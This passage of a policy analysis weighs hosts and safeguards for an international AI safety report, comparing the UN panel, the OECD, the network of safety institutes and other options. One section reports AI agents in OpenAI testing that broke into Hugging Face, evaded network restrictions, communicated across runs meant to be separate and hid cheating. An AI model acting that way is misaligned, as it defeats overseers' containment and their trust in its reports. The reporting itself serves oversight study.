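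UN hosting does not guarantee staff either. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", so the three organisations have to staff the secretariat from their current budgets. A UNESCO manager who lost two posts to cuts might recall the person she had lent to the secretariat. Governments, companies and foundations may contribute money, but the UN must disclose their contributions.

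### The panel's first publications

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's main warning was that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

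In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief covers May to July, when the agents evaded network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated.

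The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen. It described safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

This brief is a useful test of UN hosting because it dealt with a serious failure at a leading AI company. The Institute relies on such companies for access to their models, but the UN does not test OpenAI's models, so a panel with a UN secretariat could criticise OpenAI without risking its host's main work. The panel still depended on the companies for evidence, using disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face as well as an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

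But the UN has its own interest in the findings. Guterres publicly supported the brief the day it came out, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He also noted a call from a group of governments to explore an international institution that could set AI standards. In November, the UN and Barbados held an AI safety summit in Bridgetown for officials, companies and civil society groups, which was not a session of the panel. Guterres used the summit to call for an international framework with independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

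In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, a podcast interview with Goldberg, Gill said the Bridgetown summit grew out of concern about incidents in which AI models had broken into websites and acted against people's goals. The panel had just published a brief on the most prominent of these, the Hugging Face attack, with the help of a secretariat that Gill coordinates. He had a stake in the brief's conclusions, because his case for the summit would have been weaker if the panel had found the attack unimportant. There is no sign that he influenced the brief.

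When the panel first met, Guterres told its members that they were independent of every institution, "including the United Nations" (extracts from the speech are in Guterres (2026), *AI panel races against time*). Like the British government's statements about the AI Report, this was an assurance from the host. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argued that the panel's claims to independence needed more support, because the panel's assumptions about spreading AI to developing countries matched UN policy. The scientists may simply have agreed with the UN, but McNeil's objection shows that a UN host can also raise suspicion.

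Some readers also confuse the panel with its host. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported that "the UN has called for a comprehensive review" of AI, although the brief contained no recommendations and the UN had not approved it. The Princeton article made a similar mistake when it called the AI Report a British government report.

### Does UN hosting have to be slow?

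Governments agreed in September 2024 that the UN should have a scientific panel on AI. They took 11 months to settle its terms, and the panel's preliminary report came out 21 months after the agreement. The interim version of the AI Report came out much sooner, about six months after the Bletchley summit.

Almost all the extra time went into negotiating the panel's terms and choosing its members. Once the 40 scientists had met, they published in just under four months. Their September brief was also quick, and the AI Report's team does not seem to have published anything comparable on the Hugging Face incident. The panel's experience therefore suggests that governments are slow to set up a UN body, but that its scientists can work quickly once it exists.

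The panel works quickly mainly because member governments do not approve its text. An IPCC-style approval session would have added months. The scientists also released the September brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions alongside the earlier ones. They could also start from a large body of existing work, including the AI Report, whose Chair was now helping to lead the panel.

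One preliminary report and one brief are not enough to show that the panel can keep up this pace. Its first full-length cycle ends in May 2027, when its next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue in New York. The panel's scientists can choose when to publish a brief, but their annual report, like the AI Report, has to be ready for a political meeting whose date they cannot move.

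The panel's place in the UN does not guarantee its future. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review in the Assembly's 2027–28 session. Panel members' terms run until February 2029, so the Assembly could in principle change the mandate while they are still serving. A government that disliked the panel's findings could argue for a narrower mandate at the review, but it would have to persuade other governments in public.

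### Bengio's two chairs

Bengio's two posts make it easier for the groups to coordinate. He knows what each plans to cover, and can tell the panel how the AI Report's writers handled a difficult question. The two posts also make him less dependent on the UK. If the Institute delayed an edition of the AI Report, he could still discuss the evidence in another prominent place, if his UN colleagues agreed.

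The overlap makes the assessments less useful to governments that want a second opinion. If both conclude that losing control of AI is a serious risk, a minister in Brasília might mistake this for two independent confirmations, even though many of the underlying studies will be the same and the same scientist helped lead both. Other experts can correct that scientist in either group, and at the UN he shares the chair with Ressa and works with 38 other members. Still, the two reports would be a stronger check on each other if they had different leaders.

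He also has a personal interest in whether the AI Report is merged into the UN panel. A merger might reduce his workload but would probably end his final say over the text. Keeping the two apart would preserve his authority but leave him with two demanding jobs. Either choice could be right, but because he has a stake in it, the nominating countries should hear his advice without leaving the decision to him. His dual role also means that both assessments would lose a leader at once if he fell ill.

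### What a transfer to the UN would involve

In August 2024, before the UN panel existed, a Carnegie Endowment paper recommended two reports, divided much as the assessments are now. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's benefits and risks, because it could involve nearly every government. Independent scientists would lead a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI, hosted elsewhere so that they could work with less political interference.

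Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, preferred closer links. They suggested four working groups, each with help from an organisation that had staff and relevant experience. The Institute would be vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the network of AI safety institutes. They thought this would make it easier to combine the two reports if governments wanted to. They argued that scientists on short terms may leave because of the workload, while an institution retains knowledge of how it produced the last report.

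They also wanted governments to have some control over the UN panel's text because they expected this to increase its influence on policy. A council of 40 member states would approve each report and could change a passage if two thirds agreed. A country that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote. Unlike at the IPCC, one government could not block a sentence, but 27 countries could remove an accurate finding.

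The General Assembly did not adopt the council, the approval vote or the special role for the Institute, so a transfer of the AI Report would need new arrangements. The UN panel's resolution lets it create working groups and consult outside experts informally, so its scientists could perhaps treat the AI Report as the work of one group. They would then have to decide what to do with the report's writers, who are not UN appointees, and with the governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI, which could make it harder to cover cyberattacks by states or the use of AI to develop weapons.

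The AI Report could also keep its own writers and Chair while the UN employed only the secretariat. UN rules would then protect the staff from instructions by any one government. But the UK might stop paying once it no longer hosted the secretariat, and a secretariat funded "within existing resources" could be smaller than the present one.

### Other possible hosts

The Carnegie paper named three candidates to host the narrower report: the OECD, the network of AI safety institutes, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body whose members include national academies. It said each had weaknesses. Countries could also share the secretariat. In the table, the answers for the UN come mostly from its AI panel, and the others are inferences from how the organisations work.

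| Host | Who employs the staff? | Who sets the dates? | Who could stop publication? | Who owns the text? | What if the host leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | The UN, the ITU and UNESCO | The General Assembly for annual reports; the scientists for briefs | Nobody has a stated right to, though UN staff run the website | Probably the UN | Governments would have to find another host or end the work |
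| OECD | The OECD | Probably the Chair and OECD staff | Member governments, unless they waive approval | Probably the OECD | Members would need to agree on a transfer |
| Network of institutes | Each institute, with the UK likely to supply the most | The institutes together, or the coordinator | Whichever institute controls the website | The governments that pay, unless they agree otherwise | Another institute could take over |
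| University, academy or charity | The organisation | The Chair and the organisation | Its trustees or governors | The organisation or the writers | A funder would have to find a replacement |
| Several countries | Their governments or institutes | A joint committee or the Chair | No country alone, if all hold the files | Whoever the agreement names | The others carry on with fewer staff |

#### The OECD

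The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris whose members are mostly wealthy countries. It has worked on AI policy for years and already nominates a member of the AI Report's Expert Advisory Panel. The Carnegie paper presents it as a compromise because it includes many governments but is less exposed to global political disputes than the UN. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, so a British minister could not reassign them.

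The main objection to housing the secretariat at the OECD is the organisation's membership. China and India nominate experts to the AI Report but do not belong to the OECD. Officials in Beijing might trust a secretariat in Paris even less than one in London, because the OECD represents a group of countries that includes the United States. The nominating countries could ask for a separate governing board with seats for non-members. The International Energy Agency already has its own board within the OECD framework.

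Publication could also take longer. OECD committees normally clear reports by consensus before release, so the AI Report would need an exemption for its Chair to keep the final say. Without one, an American official could object to a passage about American companies, even though the United States no longer takes part in the AI Report.

#### The network of AI safety institutes

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK became its coordinator at the same time.

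The Carnegie paper describes the network as a natural successor because its members have the necessary expertise. The network could take over quickly, since the Institute's experienced staff could stay in place while colleagues from Japan or Kenya joined them. The United States was still a member in December 2025, so American scientists might contribute through the network even if their government would not endorse the AI Report.

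For the same reasons, the change might make little difference. The network appears to have no staff of its own, and the Institute, as coordinator, would probably do most of the work. When the UK took the role, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "lead from the front", which is unlikely to reassure a government worried about British influence. China is not a member of the network, and neither are most of the countries that nominate experts for the AI Report.

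Even if the institutes shared control, each would still benefit from a finding that government testing makes models safer. The writers would still be assessing their hosts' methods, with ten hosts instead of one. Araujo and colleagues noted that the EU's AI Office regulates companies, while the early British, American and Japanese institutes did not. If the AI Office helped run the secretariat, companies might be less willing to share information about their products' weaknesses.

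#### A university, academy or charity

A non-governmental host would make the secretariat most independent of ministers. The International Science Council could employ the staff, or a national academy could do so on behalf of several others. Academies have relevant experience, since their joint council reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and openly criticised the UN's staffing arrangements.

The host's trustees could write the Chair's authority into a contract and let the writers keep their copyright. They would not need to announce the results through a government press office.

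A charity hosting the secretariat would need grants, and the obvious donors include governments with AI industries and people who have made fortunes from AI companies. A donor that disliked an edition could decline to renew its grant without giving a reason. A small charity might also give in if a company threatened to sue over a critical passage, whereas a government could afford to defend the text.

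Governments might also pay less attention to the results. The nominating countries could keep the Expert Advisory Panel, but a charity has no diplomats to remind them to send comments. Mila would be the quickest choice, since five of its people already work in the secretariat, but it is the Chair's own institute.

#### Several countries

The AI Report's work is now split between London and Montreal, and it could be split further. Morse and colleagues' plan for the UN panel suggests one way to do this, with a different organisation supporting each group of writers. The Institute might help with the chapter on cyberattacks, for example, while a team in Singapore handled labour markets and one in Nairobi coordinated translations.

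Dividing the tasks would be safer than dividing the chapters, which would leave the Institute in charge of the subjects where it has the greatest interest. Singapore could collate the comments on cyberattacks and London those on labour markets, so that neither handled many comments on its own research. If the UK later withdrew, the other teams could continue the work, as other hosts did after the United States ended its support for an IPCC unit.

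The arrangement would cost more to manage. Staff would work under different employment laws and in distant time zones, and someone would have to settle disagreements between them. A writer in São Paulo who needed a decision on a deadline might wait two days for three offices to reply. Countries would also need to agree on who pays, or the team from the richest country would end up with most of the work.

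### Safeguards that need no new host

The UK could adopt most of the protections by revising the 2024 rules, which already call for an update before further reports. It would not have to wait for the participating countries to choose another host for the secretariat.

#### A written host agreement

The UK government could sign a short agreement with the Chair and invite the nominating countries to endorse it. The agreement would set out whose instructions the staff follow and how many staff the Institute provides, and it would bar those staff from working on passages about the Institute's research. It should also specify who chooses the next Chair, because otherwise the UK could choose Bengio's successor alone despite these protections.

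If ministers agreed that the staff must follow the Chair's instructions on everything concerning the text, doing so would become government policy. An official who received a conflicting order could cite the agreement when refusing it.

The main weakness is that a court would probably not order ministers to honour such a promise, and a new government could cancel it. Negotiating with 29 countries could also take longer than preparing an edition. The IPCC's 1989 memorandum has the opposite problem, because the secretariat's terms have been very hard to change without both hosts' consent. The UK could avoid this by limiting its agreement to three years.

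#### A publication guarantee

A guarantee would require the host to release the text within, say, ten days of the Chair's approval. If the host missed the deadline, the Chair could publish the text elsewhere. The open licence would take effect on approval instead of on release, so publishing elsewhere would not infringe the Crown's copyright. Mila would hold a complete copy of the final files. The host could not delay publication because a minister had yet to sign the foreword.

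Sometimes a host has a good reason to delay release, for example if officials notice two days beforehand that a footnote would help someone build a biological weapon. The guarantee could allow one short delay if the host explained it in writing to the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel. An official might invent a security concern, but would have to describe it to scientists who could judge whether it was plausible. The guarantee would not prevent pressure at earlier stages, when staff choose which comments to emphasise.

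#### Notice before withdrawal

The UK could promise a year's notice before it stopped hosting, which would cover one full edition. That much notice would have made a large difference to the IPCC scientists who lost their American support staff within weeks. The promise should apply to staff numbers and hours, because otherwise the Institute could remain the official host while leaving half the posts empty.

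Ministers may resist a year's notice because it would restrict what they could do in an emergency or a spending cut. Staff could also still resign. The host could reduce the damage by putting a few months' salaries into an account that Mila or another partner could use for replacements, though this would tie up money that might never be needed. The host should also hand over the mailbox and files before leaving, since the new staff would need the reviewers' correspondence.

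#### Mixed staffing

The Institute and Mila both already employ staff in the AI Report's secretariat, so one person from each could work together on every summary of the Expert Advisory Panel's views. If one called an objection "minor" and the other called it "serious", they would pass the original comment to the Chair.

This would double some of the work in the busiest weeks of the year and give little protection against a mistake that both institutions were inclined to make, such as trusting Bengio's judgement too readily. Staff on loan from other nominating countries could help, but their own governments would decide their next jobs. Poorer countries would also find it harder to lend staff, so the UK or other donors might need to pay for someone from Kenya or the Philippines.

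#### Published review comments

The secretariat could publish the reviewers' comments, the writers' replies and its own summaries a few months after each edition. Readers could then check whether it had described an objection fairly. This would take staff time, and some governments and companies would be more guarded in their comments.

The secretariat could reduce both drawbacks by having an outside academy check a random sample of 100 comments in confidence. The academy would compare each with the summary and the final text, then publish only its conclusions. Fewer people would have to read the comments, but the public would have to trust the academy, and the sample might miss an important comment. The AI Report could also keep earlier versions of each publication online, as the UN panel has promised to do with its brief. That would cost almost nothing, but it would show only the changes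 made after release.
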